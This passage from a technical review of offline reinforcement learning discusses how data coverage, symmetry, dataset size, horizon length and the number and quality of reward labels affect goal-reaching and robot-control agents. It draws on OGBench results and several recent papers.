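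The researchers estimate this coverage with a score based on hand-picked features such as the number of agents. The score rises as they add training tasks, but this does not confirm the theory, because adding a task can never increase the distance to the nearest training task. A count of occupied grid cells has the same weakness.

### Whether an algorithm can use varied data

Adding varied data can even make some algorithms worse. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained agents on reward-labelled data for one task, then added recordings of agents pursuing other objectives. Performance fell for TD3+BC, AWAC and IQL, which all stay close to the recorded behaviour, and fell by more than half on a simulated humanoid. Plain TD3, which has no such constraint, improved. The added data increased both size and variety, so an algorithm may benefit from neither. These results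 also support Yarats and colleagues' finding that TD3 used mixed data better than TD3+BC did.

*Context-smoothed pre-training* lets a policy use actions from similar situations. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed it in *TMRL* for imitation policies trained on near-optimal demonstrations without rewards. An ordinary imitation policy may give the right action almost no probability in an unfamiliar situation, and online fine-tuning will then rarely find it.

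The method adds noise to the policy's input $c$, which might be a robot's state or a goal:

$$\tilde c = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,c + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon.$$

When $\bar\alpha = 1$, the input has no noise and the policy imitates the recorded actions precisely. The input becomes almost pure noise as $\bar\alpha$ approaches 0, and the policy then chooses from the whole range of recorded actions. At values in between, the policy can't fully distinguish similar situations, so it also uses actions recorded in them. The policy trains at every noise level and is given the current level, so the level can be changed after pre-training.

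Hong and colleagues prove a limit on how different the policy's actions can be in two situations, for a simple version that adds Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p_\sigma(\cdot \mid c),\, p_\sigma(\cdot \mid c')\big) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\|w\|}{\sigma}\,\|c-c'\|,$$

where $w$ is standard Gaussian noise. In one dimension, $\mathbb{E}|w|$ is about 0.8. If two situations are 1 unit apart and $\sigma$ is 2, the total variation distance is at most 0.4, so the two action distributions overlap by at least 60 per cent. The overlap is only useful if the recorded actions in the nearby situation would also work in the new one.

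To test smoothing, the researchers pre-trained policies on OGBench's large point maze and evaluated them in the giant one. They also trained a robot arm to move a cube and tested it from starting positions outside the training data. They measured the share of starting positions from which at least one of several attempts succeeded. Smoothing did better than ordinary imitation on both tasks. With the cube, neither ordinary imitation nor PostBC, an earlier method that adds noise to the actions, ever succeeded. The policies trained on the same kind of data, so the improvement did not come from collecting more data.

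During online fine-tuning, TMRL keeps the smoothed policy fixed and trains a second policy to choose the noise level at each moment. TMRL succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time on both the maze and cube tasks. DSRL, which steers an ordinary imitation policy without adjustable noise, succeeded about 90 per cent of the time in the maze but almost never with the cube. On three tasks with real robot arms, TMRL reached near-perfect success within an hour of practice, while DSRL mostly failed. Hong and colleagues warn that borrowed actions can be unsafe on a real robot.

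### When pessimism generalises

Yang and colleagues suspected that pessimism kept CQL from reaching unseen goals. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the pattern of pessimism matters more than its strength. They study agents that train with rewards in environments with a known symmetry.

In the test environment, a two-jointed arm has its shoulder fixed somewhere on a circle, and its hand must reach the centre. Rotating the whole arrangement does not change which torques are best. The agent trains with the shoulder at four positions, 90 degrees apart, and the test uses positions all around the circle.

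If a value function underestimates the same action by the same amount at all four positions, its errors respect the symmetry. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that a network trained on such values can still generalise perfectly, however large the underestimates are. The theorem assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that the best action's value exceeds the others by a large enough margin. They also prove that small underestimates that break the symmetry can do more harm than large ones that respect it.

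Networks of ordinary size behaved similarly. With underestimates of up to 1, symmetric and asymmetric values both gave perfect returns of 1.0 at the training positions, but at new positions the return was 0.99 with symmetric values and 0.68 with asymmetric ones. With symmetric underestimates of up to 10, the return at new positions was still 0.99.

This could explain CQL's difficulty with the two circles. The recordings covered mainly the upper half, so pessimism would have lowered values much more in the lower half, even though the same rule works in both. Weighted imitation avoids this penalty, but pessimistic training might also generalise if it underestimated values equally around the circle.

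In another experiment, Weltevrede and colleagues trained IQL on recordings from just one shoulder position and compared five ways of training the policy. Three of these were training on the original data only, training on the original data plus copies rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, and using a *consistency loss*, which pushes the policy to choose the same torques for an observation and its rotated copy. The table shows their average returns at new positions over 20 seeds.

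| Recordings | Original data only | Rotated copies added | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Suboptimal recordings with the consistency loss led to better results than expert recordings with neither the loss nor rotated copies. The researchers supplied the missing variety by building the symmetry into training instead of recording the arm elsewhere. The same approach could work for two cubes on a table if moving or rotating the whole scene left the task unchanged, but rotating recordings of separate cubes would not produce an example of a stack.

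## Very large datasets and different data types on OGBench

If researchers don't know a symmetry they can build into training, variety has to come from the recorded data. OGBench's scripts can drive the same robot through the same maze in several styles, so researchers can compare types of data directly. The scripts can also run indefinitely, and a later study used them to record up to a billion transitions per task.

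### The same maze with different recordings

Park and colleagues trained six methods on the OGBench datasets. The table shows success rates for four of them, averaged over eight seeds. The navigate datasets contain long journeys between random destinations, the stitch datasets trips of at most four cells, and the explore datasets erratic wandering.

| Maze and data | GCBC | GCIQL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
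| AntMaze medium, navigate | 29% | 71% | 95% | 96% |
| AntMaze medium, stitch | 45% | 29% | 53% | 94% |
| AntMaze medium, explore | 2% | 13% | 3% | 37% |
| AntMaze large, navigate | 24% | 34% | 83% | 91% |
| AntMaze large, stitch | 3% | 7% | 11% | 67% |
| AntMaze large, explore | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| HumanoidMaze medium, navigate | 8% | 27% | 60% | 89% |
| HumanoidMaze medium, stitch | 29% | 12% | 36% | 88% |

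The navigate and stitch datasets for a maze have the same number of transitions, so quantity cannot explain the difference in results. In the large AntMaze, CRL's success rate fell from 83 per cent on navigate to 11 per cent on stitch. CRL estimates the value of the recorded behaviour, and no trip in the stitch data goes further than four cells. HIQL estimates the value of the best behaviour that the data allow, so it can join trips together. Its success rate still fell more on stitch as the routes grew longer, from 96 to 94 per cent in the medium maze, from 91 to 67 in the large one and from 65 to 2 in the giant one.

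GCBC, which only imitates, did better in both medium mazes when trained on short trips than on navigate data. A likely reason is that the robot visits several destinations in turn in each navigate recording, so hindsight relabeling often pairs an action with a place that the robot reached after a detour. In a short trip, the robot goes more or less straight to the end.

The explore datasets are five times as large as the navigate datasets and cover a wide area, yet in the large maze the best of the six methods succeeded only 10 per cent of the time. The extra data did not make up for the lack of purposeful movement, which means an agent has to assemble any useful route from many tiny pieces.

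### How much noise a script should add

For the robot arm, play data come from scripts that follow a plan over several steps, while noisy data come from scripts that react only to the current state. Park and colleagues report that current methods often struggle with the play data. A policy that uses only the current state cannot fully reproduce a script whose next action also depends on what it was doing earlier. On the play data for one cube, the best of the six methods succeeded 68 per cent of the time.

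They also varied the amount of noise in the noisy scripts. Success at moving a single cube reached 99 per cent with a suitable amount of noise but fell to 6 per cent without any, even though every action in the noiseless data was an expert's. They conclude that people collecting data for goal-reaching may need to prioritise coverage much more than optimality.

The noisy arm scripts still pick up cubes and put them down, so their noise adds variety around useful behaviour. The explore data are also noisy and varied but contain little useful behaviour, which may explain their poor results.

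### Unfamiliar states on the way to a familiar goal

An earlier study helps explain why perfect demonstrations can be poor training data. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) found that a policy is often already very good in states like those in its dataset, but its mistakes in new states hold it back. A policy that follows a narrow path will sooner or later leave it. If it has a 1 per cent chance of straying at each step, it has an 87 per cent chance of straying at least once in 200 steps. Demonstrations recorded without noise contain no examples of how to recover.

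An agent can therefore fail to reach a goal that appears many times in its data because some state on the way there is unfamiliar. The study recommends collecting data with high coverage, even if the behaviour is suboptimal, or using the learned values to keep improving the policy while it acts.

The same study varied the amount of data for the value function and for the policy separately. If success rises when only the policy gets more data, then the policy is the weak point. Park and colleagues did this in eight environments, using methods that finish learning values before they train a policy. They compared three ways of turning values into actions:

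- *AWR* imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a high advantage, much like the weighted imitation in GOAT.
- *DDPG+BC* changes the policy's action in whichever direction raises its estimated value, with a penalty for departing from recorded actions.
- *SfBC* samples several actions from an imitation policy and takes the one with the highest value.

Suppose the data contain torques of 0.2 and 0.4, and the estimated value rises with torque up to 0.6. AWR will move the policy towards 0.4, but nothing in its objective pushes it further. DDPG+BC can raise the torque past 0.4 until its behavioral cloning penalty outweighs the gain in estimated value.

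DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. With CRL's values in a large AntMaze, DDPG+BC averaged 58 per cent across all the amounts of data, and AWR averaged 37 per cent. The choice between DDPG+BC and AWR often mattered more than how the values were learned. If a larger dataset gives disappointing results, the policy may therefore not be making full use of the values the agent has learned.

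### From 1 million to 1 billion transitions

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether existing algorithms could solve hard tasks given enough data. The tasks were to rearrange eight cubes, solve the 20-button and 24-button puzzles, and walk a humanoid through a giant maze. For each task, they used OGBench's scripts to record datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion reward-free transitions. The collection method stayed the same, but larger datasets contained more arrangements of cubes and buttons, so coverage grew with size.

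They wanted to rule out unseen goals as an explanation for failure. They say they removed some evaluation goals that might need out-of-distribution generalisation, but the only removal they identify is a cube-swapping goal from an easier task that served as a check. Agents also received only the relevant part of each goal, such as the cubes' positions, and no camera images. If success stops rising under these conditions, unfamiliar goals are probably not the cause.

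A goal is "in-distribution" here if the scripts could have produced it, even if they never did. The largest dataset for the 24-button puzzle contains about 10 million button presses, too few to visit all 16.8 million configurations. Most exact pairings of start and goal must also be missing from the dataset.

Four standard methods were trained for 5 million updates with four seeds. Flow BC uses flow matching to imitate the recorded actions. IQL and CRL learn values as before, and SAC+BC learns values while keeping its policy close to the recorded actions. The table gives success rates on the three arm tasks for IQL, CRL and SAC+BC, and for three other methods that shorten the horizon.

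| Task and transitions | IQL | CRL | SAC+BC | n-step SAC+BC | Hierarchical flow BC | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes, 1 million | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Eight cubes, 10 million | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| Eight cubes, 100 million | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26% | 36% |
| Eight cubes, 1 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 21% |
| 20 buttons, 1 million | 8% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
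| 20 buttons, 10 million | 20% | 0% | 19% | 40% | 3% | 95% |
| 20 buttons, 100 million | 20% | 15% | 19% | 71% | 6% | 96% |
| 20 buttons, 1 billion | 19% | 19% | 16% | 71% | 5% | 96% |
| 24 buttons, 1 million | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 24 buttons, 10 million | 18% | 0% | 14% | 16% | 2% | 57% |
| 24 buttons, 100 million | 13% | 2% | 14% | 21% | 4% | 64% |
| 24 buttons, 1 billion | 12% | 12% | 16% | 36% | 4% | 71% |

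On the 20-button puzzle, IQL stopped improving at 10 million transitions and SAC+BC barely improved after 1 million. Both levelled off near 20 per cent success because they usually solved one of the five goals and almost never the other four. CRL reached the same level with more data. Flow BC never got above 1 per cent on any arm task.

CRL did much better in the maze, where its success rate rose from 40 per cent with 1 million transitions to 84 per cent with 10 million, then fell to 76 per cent with 100 million. The scores varied greatly between seeds, so the drop may not be real.

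Park and colleagues checked that the standard methods could learn from these scripts. On tasks with two cubes or 16 buttons, the methods generally improved with more data. On the hard tasks, the researchers tried to improve SAC+BC with networks of up to 591 million parameters, transformers, larger batches and several other changes. Some of these helped on some tasks, especially in the maze, but none was as effective overall as shortening the horizon.

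### How errors build up over a long task

SAC+BC and IQL learn the value of an action by *bootstrapping*, which means using their own estimate of the next state's value as part of the training target. As with FB, errors in that estimate then spread to preceding states, and each update may add more.

Suppose each update adds an error $b$ in the same direction. For a task of $H$ steps, if every update looks $n$ steps ahead, the total error at the start is

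$$b\,\big(1 + \gamma^n + \gamma^{2n} + \dots + \gamma^{H-n}\big) = b\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

Without discounting, the accumulated error is $bH/n$. With $b = 0.1$ and $H = 512$, one-step updates accumulate an error of about 51. 64-step updates use the agent's own estimates only 8 times, so their error is 0.8.

Park and colleagues tested this in a simulated combination lock. Each state has one correct action, which moves the agent forward, and one wrong action, which sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. At the first state, a wrong action wastes one step, so the true values of the two actions differ by 1. If both value estimates have the same error of 51, the agent still chooses correctly, but if the errors differ by just over 2 per cent, the wrong action can look better.

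The lock's data covered every state and action evenly, so missing experience could not explain any failure. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, performance fell faster for an agent with one-step updates than for one with 64-step updates. The one-step agent's value estimates were also much further from the true values, even though both agents matched their own training targets about equally well. The errors were larger in states further from the end of the lock, as the calculation predicts. Larger networks and slower learning did little to reduce them.

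This may also be why CRL did well in the giant maze. It learns which states tend to follow which actions by comparing real future states with random ones, so it does not build new estimates on earlier ones.

### What shortening the horizon restores

The *n-step SAC+BC* in the table is SAC+BC with networks of the same size as before, but with updates that span 25 steps in the puzzles and 50 in the other tasks. With 1 billion transitions, the longer updates raised success from 16 to 71 per cent on the 20-button puzzle and from 16 to 36 per cent on the 24-button puzzle. With 100 million transitions, they raised success in the maze from 36 to 91 per cent.

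It made no difference with eight cubes, where the policy seems to be the obstacle. Even with perfect values, one network would have to produce the right small movement for every distant arrangement of cubes. *Hierarchical flow BC* divides this job between one policy that proposes a nearby subgoal and another that acts to reach it. It scored 27 per cent on the eight cubes, compared with 0 for ordinary flow BC, although both methods only imitate the data.

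The study introduces *SHARSA*, a method that shortens both horizons. It generates 32 possible subgoals by imitation, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and imitates the recorded actions that lead there. With 10 million transitions, it solved the 20-button puzzle 95 per cent of the time, while IQL and SAC+BC stayed below 20 per cent with 100 times as much data. The smaller dataset therefore contained enough information to solve the puzzle, but the standard methods could not use it.

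That argument is weaker for the other arm tasks. One of the five goals in the 24-button puzzle remained unsolved by every method at every size, and on two of the five goals with eight cubes, no method exceeded 6 per cent. Nobody has shown that even a billion transitions contain enough information to solve those goals.

With just 1 million transitions, the ranking on the puzzles reversed. SAC+BC solved the 20-button puzzle 17 per cent of the time, while SHARSA's success rate rounded to 0. A researcher comparing the methods at the usual dataset size would have picked the one that benefits least from more data. However, the researchers tuned each method on the largest datasets, which may have disadvantaged some methods on the smallest ones.

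Looking many steps ahead can also make the value estimate too low, because the estimate then depends on the recorded actions over those steps, which may have been poor. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) avoids this by training a model to generate the state that the current policy would reach after any chosen number of steps. An occupancy model like InFOM's also generates distant states, but without specifying how many steps ahead they are. Chung and colleagues limit the number of steps because very distant states are hard to predict. Across 100 OGBench tasks, their method, trained with rewards, had an average success rate 14 per cent higher than the strongest alternative.

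### Unique transitions and training samples

A billion recorded transitions are only useful if the agent trains on them for long enough. Each update in the 2025 study used a batch of 1,024 samples, so 5 million updates used

$$5{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}024 = 5.12 \text{ billion samples}$$

whatever the size of the dataset. On average, training drew each transition 5,120 times from the smallest dataset and about 5 times from the largest. Park and colleagues also report success after 1 million updates, which makes it possible to compare the effect of more data with that of more training. The table does this for n-step SAC+BC on the 20-button puzzle.

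| Unique transitions | Draws of each, 1 million updates | Success | Draws of each, 5 million updates | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,024 | 0% | 5,120 | 0% |
| 10 million | 102 | 15% | 512 | 40% |
| 100 million | 10 | 19% | 51 | 71% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 20% | 5 | 71% |

After 1 million updates, increasing the dataset from 10 million to 1 billion transitions raised success by only 5 percentage points. After 5 million updates, increasing it from 10 million to 100 million transitions raised success by 31 points, but increasing it further to 1 billion added nothing. Stopping at 1 million updates would therefore have made data beyond 10 million transitions look almost useless for this method.

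More training can also reduce success when data are scarce. On the 24-button puzzle with 1 million transitions, IQL's success fell from 13 per cent after 1 million updates to 0 after 5 million. This looks like overfitting, which could also explain InFOM's low returns with its smallest pre-training sets. However, HIQL improved from 6 to 27 per cent in the giant maze over the same period, also with 1 million transitions.

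SHARSA may have done worse on the eight cubes with 1 billion transitions than with 100 million because it was trained for too few updates. After 1 million updates, its success rate was about the same with either dataset, 20 and 19 per cent. After 5 million, it was 36 per cent with the smaller dataset but only 21 per cent with the larger one. The researchers tried training five times longer on the largest datasets only with SAC+BC. This helped in the maze but made no significant difference on the arm tasks, so SAC+BC's plateau on those tasks is probably not due to too few updates.

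The scaling curves for ABI also count samples rather than unique transitions. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) report that ABI used 24 times fewer pre-training samples than TD-JEPA, an earlier method, to match its average return on simulated bodies from ExORL. ABI thus needed much less training on existing recordings, but the result does not show that it could learn from 24 times fewer recordings.

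On OGBench, ABI raised the average success rate of an imitation policy from 3.0 to 38.6 per cent without updating the policy. It used its learned values to steer the policy's proposed actions and choose among them. When Yao and colleagues used different methods to evaluate the same proposals, ABI's success rate was more than twice TD-JEPA's. The imitation policy could already generate much better actions than the ones it usually took, and finding them required better value estimates rather than more recordings.

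## How the number and quality of reward labels limit success

The goal-reaching agents in the billion-transition experiments needed no reward labels, because they could check whether a state matched the goal. When a reward function defines the task instead, the agent has to learn from labelled states which states are worth reaching. A good model of the dynamics then helps it reach the states it has learned to value, even if it has learned to value the wrong ones.

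### InFOM with 5,000 to 500,000 labels

Zheng and colleagues varied the size of InFOM's labelled dataset on two OGBench tasks. In one, a robot arm moves a single cube to the front of the table, and in the other it presses buttons on a 4 × 4 board until all of them have turned from red to blue. They tested seven sizes, from 5,000 to 500,000 transitions, with eight random seeds for each. Success rates rose consistently on both tasks as the dataset grew. The paper only plots these results, but in its main experiments, which used 500,000 labelled transitions, InFOM succeeded 78 per cent of the time on the cube task and 24 per cent on the button task.

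Zheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more accurate reward predictor, but they do not report its accuracy. A larger labelled set also gives the Q network and the policy more states and actions to train on, and InFOM keeps training its encoder and occupancy model on the same transitions. Fine-tuning has a standard length of 500,000 updates of 256 transitions each, so it uses each transition about 25,600 times in the smallest set and 256 times in the largest. The agents with few labels may therefore have failed because their policies overfitted, even if their reward predictors were adequate.

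An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving every agent the same 500,000 transitions but revealing only some of the rewards. The predictor would fill in the others, and any difference in success would come from the labels. Measuring the predictor's error would also help if the test included states that the occupancy model generates, because InFOM estimates Q from the predicted rewards for those states.

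### Ten successes among 5,000 labels

Suppose 0.2 per cent of the labelled states show the red cube resting on the blue one. A set of 5,000 labels then contains ten successes. A random set of 500 contains one on average and has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. If states are recorded twenty times a second, all ten successes could come from half a second of a single stack, which would give the predictor little evidence about which details of the scene matter.

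For example, the reward predictor might learn to predict a reward of 1 whenever the red cube is directly above the blue one, even while the gripper is still holding it there. If the gripper is holding the red cube above the blue one in 0.1 per cent of the states in a test set, the predictor could still be right about the other 99.9 per cent.

The agent now compares two actions by averaging predicted rewards over 16 generated futures, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If it lowers the cube and lets go, 12 futures show a finished stack and four show a cube that has fallen off, so the estimate is 75. If it holds the cube still, 15 futures show the cube hovering, and the estimate is about 94. The agent therefore holds the cube in the air and never earns a reward. Five mistakes in 5,000 states were enough to change the policy, because the agent chooses actions that lead to the states the predictor overrates.

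InFOM's expectile loss can make this worse, because it favours high estimates even when they come from false positives.

### Labels that leave out the best states

A large labelled dataset can still lack the high-reward examples that matter most. Zheng and colleagues tested this on Cheetah run and Quadruped jump, where rewards vary continuously and even mediocre behaviour gets some reward. They took a million transitions collected by RND, removed those with rewards above a cut-off, and sampled 500,000 of the rest for fine-tuning. InFOM kept 85 per cent of its normal performance when the cut-off was the 0.8 quantile, which removes the top fifth of rewards, but only 9 per cent when it was the 0.2 quantile.

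The reward predictor cannot reliably rank states that are better than any in its labelled data. Suppose every labelled Cheetah moves slowly and has a reward of at most 0.1. One predictor might continue the upward trend at higher speeds, while another levels off at 0.1. Both fit the labels equally well, but the second gives a trot and a gallop the same value, so the agent has no reason to gallop. The occupancy model may have learned about galloping from the reward-free data, but it contains no information about whether galloping earns more reward.

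However, the experiment changes more than the range of rewards. The lowest fifth of a million transitions contains only about 200,000, so a sample of 500,000 must include repeats. The cut-off also removes the actions recorded in fast-moving states, so the policy cannot learn from them. The 91 per cent loss is the combined effect of missing rewards, missing actions and fewer distinct transitions. A further experiment could isolate the effect of the labels by hiding the high rewards but keeping their states and actions in the fine-tuning set.

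### A denser reward for the Jaco arm

A label can also be more or less informative. With the Jaco arm's sparse reward, most labelled states only show that the hand has not reached its target. For the denser reward mentioned earlier, Zheng and colleagues used

$$r(s,g) = -\|s-g\|_2,$$

where $g$ is the target position, so that every label shows how far the arm is from the target. They fine-tuned ReBRAC with this reward on two of the four reaching tasks and scored it with the original one.

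ReBRAC did much better, but the size of the improvement is unclear. According to the text, its gap to InFOM was 3.6 times smaller, but according to the plot's caption, its performance was 3.6 times higher. On these two tasks, InFOM averaged 738 and ReBRAC averaged 50 with sparse rewards, so ReBRAC's improved score would be about 547 based on the text or about 181 based on the caption.

In either case, ReBRAC benefited from more informative labels without needing more of them. The sparse labels were still useful, since InFOM scored 738 with them. ReBRAC has to pass a rare reward back one state at a time, whereas InFOM's occupancy model connects an action directly to distant states. The number of successes an agent needs in its labels therefore depends on how it learns values.

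### Giving unlabelled data a reward of zero

An agent with a few reward labels and many unlabelled recordings can use a reward predictor to fill in the missing rewards. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tests a simpler method called *unlabeled data sharing* (UDS), which gives every unlabelled transition the lowest possible reward, here 0.

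Giving unlabelled data a reward of 0 can work even though many of those rewards are wrong. Suppose someone labels a random 1 per cent of the cube recordings and gives everything else a reward of 0. The average reward for a finished stack falls from 1 to 0.01, but all other states still get 0, so stacking remains the best policy. The method is riskier when the labelled and unlabelled data come from different situations. If stacks with the blue cube on the left appear only in the unlabelled data, the agent has no direct evidence that they earn a reward.

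False positives from a learned predictor can do more harm than zeros. Yu and colleagues express the loss due to wrong rewards as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\text{data}}(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\big(r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)\big),$$

where $d^{\text{data}}$ and $d^\pi$ are the shares of time that the recorded behaviour and the learned policy spend on each state-action pair, and $\hat r$ is the assigned reward. Hovering makes up 0.001 of the data but about 0.94 of the mistaken policy's time, and its reward is 1 too high. Both brackets are negative, so hovering adds about 94 to the loss. A reward of 0 is never too high, so UDS cannot add to the loss in this way at pairs the policy visits more often than the data do.

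In a medium-sized AntMaze with 10,000 labelled expert transitions, an agent trained on the labelled data alone scored 17. Adding unlabelled recordings and giving them all a reward of zero, a method called UDS, raised the score to 83, the same as with the true rewards. Labelling the recordings with a learned reward predictor instead reduced the score to 0. In a large maze, the agent scored 1 with only the labelled data, 33 with UDS, 50 with true rewards and 0 with the predictor. Yu and colleagues suggest that the predictors could not generalise from so few labels. But on one task, closing a door with a robot arm, the predictor succeeded 99 per cent of the time and UDS only 12 per cent.

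They also varied the quality of both kinds of data for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones. The next table shows average scores over ten seeds. For "selected" data, the agent keeps only the unlabelled transitions whose conservative value estimates are high compared with those of the labelled ones.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled only | All data, zero rewards | Selected data, zero rewards | All data, true rewards |
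|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77 | 79 | 82 | 86 |
| Expert | Medium | 77 | 65 | 78 | 65 |
| Expert | Expert | 77 | 108 | 106 | 112 |
| Medium | Random | 29 | 10 | 33 | 39 |
| Medium | Expert | 29 | 107 | 109 | 108 |
| Random | Medium | 10 | 47 | 64 | 70 |
| Random | Expert | 10 | 96 | 101 | 103 |

The difference between the scores with zero and true rewards shows how much the missing labels lowered performance. It is 7 points or less in five of the seven rows, and 29 and 23 points in the other two. The quality of the unlabelled data often mattered more than their labels. Adding expert recordings to random labelled data raised the score from 10 to 96, even though the recordings were given zero rewards. But these recordings already showed the robot doing the task well, so the result is not evidence that unlabelled data can make up for poor labels on an unseen goal. When the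 labelled data were medium and the unlabelled data were random, adding all the unlabelled data with zero rewards gave a lower score than using the labelled data alone.

### Lowering uncertain rewards

The uncertainty penalty of Hu and colleagues is a compromise between trusting a predictor and assigning zeros everywhere. With features $\phi(s,a)$ and fitted weights $\hat\theta$, the cautious estimate is

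$$\tilde r(s,a) = \max\big(0,\ \phi(s,a)^\top\hat\theta - \alpha\,\sigma(s,a)\big), \qquad \sigma(s,a) = \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}.$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ records which feature directions the labels cover. In the simplest case, each kind of state has its own feature, and $\sigma$ is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$ after $n$ labels for that kind of state. Suppose the predicted reward is 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 1. After three labels, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the agent counts the reward as 0.1. After 99 labels, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the agent counts it as 0.5.

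If the agent had never seen a label for a hovering cube, this penalty could have kept it from pursuing the false positive. But the penalty only helps if the features distinguish hovering from stacking. If they represent both as "red above blue", labels for real stacks also make the agent confident about hovering.

### Inferring a task from 10,000 labels

FB and HILP use labels to choose among policies they have already learned. In the InFOM experiments, Zheng and colleagues inferred a task vector for each method from about 10,000 labelled transitions. They then fine-tuned both methods with IQL on the full labelled set, so the reported scores do not measure performance with only 10,000 labels.

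FB's vector is the average of the labelled states' features, weighted by reward. HILP uses least squares to find the vector that best predicts rewards from the change in features between consecutive states. Both vectors had 512 numbers, so 10,000 labels is about 20 per number. When rewards are 0 or 1, only states with a reward of 1 affect the direction of FB's vector. If 0.2 per cent of the 10,000 states are successes, that direction depends on 20 states.

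More labels reduce noise in the result, but they do not correct a bias in where the labelled states come from. Suppose a state is a position on a line, and the features only allow predictions that are a straight-line function of position. The table shows the least-squares predictions for labels spread evenly over three positions and for labels that rarely fall on the best position.

| Position | True reward | Share of even labels | Prediction | Share of skewed labels | Prediction |
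|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 33% | 0.00 | 50% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0 | 33% | 0.40 | 49% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 0.80 | 1% | −0.09 |

With the skewed labels, the best position gets the lowest prediction. A downward slope fits the common positions well, and the large error at position 3 has very little effect on the fit. Ten times as many labels in the same proportions would give the same line.

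*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* addresses this problem with a method called BLS, which divides the labelled states into a high-reward set $G$ and a low-reward set $N$. Starting from the least-squares vector, it minimises

$$\log\sum_{s\in G}e^{-\phi(s)^\top z} + \log\sum_{s\in N}e^{\phi(s)^\top z},$$

with a penalty for moving too far from the least-squares predictions. The loss falls when predictions rise for states in $G$ or fall for states in $N$. In the three-position example, this would favour an upward slope, which ranks position 3 highest despite fitting the common positions less well.

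BLS raised average success on OGBench for all five types of pre-trained features tested, without changing the networks. With FB, success rose from 78 to 89 per cent in the medium AntMaze with navigate data, but fell from 52 to 46 per cent in the large maze with stitch data. Better task inference can therefore raise some low success rates that might otherwise be blamed on pre-training.

### The donut example

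Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) show the same problem in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, using a point that moves around a donut-shaped region. They pre-trained FB on a reward-free random walk dataset with many states near the hole and few near the outer edge. They then defined three tasks whose rewards formed a square, two circles and a cross. FB's usual calculation of the task vector produced blurred reward maps that mainly fitted the densely sampled inner region. A different task vector recovered the shapes with the same features, so the failure came from inferring the task, not from the features.

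Their method, ZOL, searches for a better vector by asking where the corresponding policy would go. FB already estimates how readily a policy reaches each state, relative to how common that state is in the data. Averaging over starting states $s_0$ and their actions $a_0$ therefore gives an estimate of how much more often the policy visits each pair than the dataset does:

$$w_z(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi_z}(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}(s,a)} \approx (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s_0,a_0,z)\big]^\top B(s,a).$$

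ZOL uses these weights to estimate the policy's average reward from the labelled data, and adjusts $z$ to increase that estimate. In the earlier concentrability example, stacks made up 10 per cent of dataset A and 40 per cent of the stacking policy's time. Each recorded stack therefore gets a weight of 4, and the weighted average reward is $0.1 \times 4 \times 1 = 0.4$, which is the policy's true average reward. Dataset B contains no stacks, so no weighting can recover the reward from stacking.

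The weights are only estimates, so ZOL keeps them positive, limits extreme values and penalises large changes to the original task vector. It also subtracts the average reward from every label, because a constant bonus, such as one for staying upright, could otherwise lead it to choose a policy that does nothing.

ZOL, which addresses biased labels, scored an average of 627 across 16 tasks with ExORL's RND data, compared with 593 for FB. Across eight OGBench datasets, average success rose only from 45 per cent with FB to 47 per cent with ZOL. With two cubes, ZOL succeeded about 1 per cent of the time and FB never did. Asadulaev and colleagues acknowledge that the correction depends on FB's features and can do little for tasks that require long periods outside the recorded region. They did not test how performance changes with the number of labels, so their results do not show how few would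 be enough.

### Choosing what to label

An agent that can practise the task may be able to collect its own labels. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) start with a pre-trained agent that does not know the reward function. Their method, OpTI-BFM, tracks which reward functions are still plausible and picks a policy that would do well under a favourable one. If the policy receives little reward, the agent rules out that function. OpTI-BFM identified and optimised an unseen reward function within a few episodes.

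This optimism is the opposite of the caution that Hu and colleagues recommend. It makes sense because the agent can check its guesses, whereas an agent that cannot interact with the environment may act on a mistaken guess until the evaluation. Even a handful of episodes can contain many labels: if each lasts 1,000 steps, as in ExORL's locomotion tasks, five episodes provide 5,000 rewards.

When practice is impossible, a person can instead choose which recorded states to label. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, bound how far the learned policy falls short after $b$ labels by

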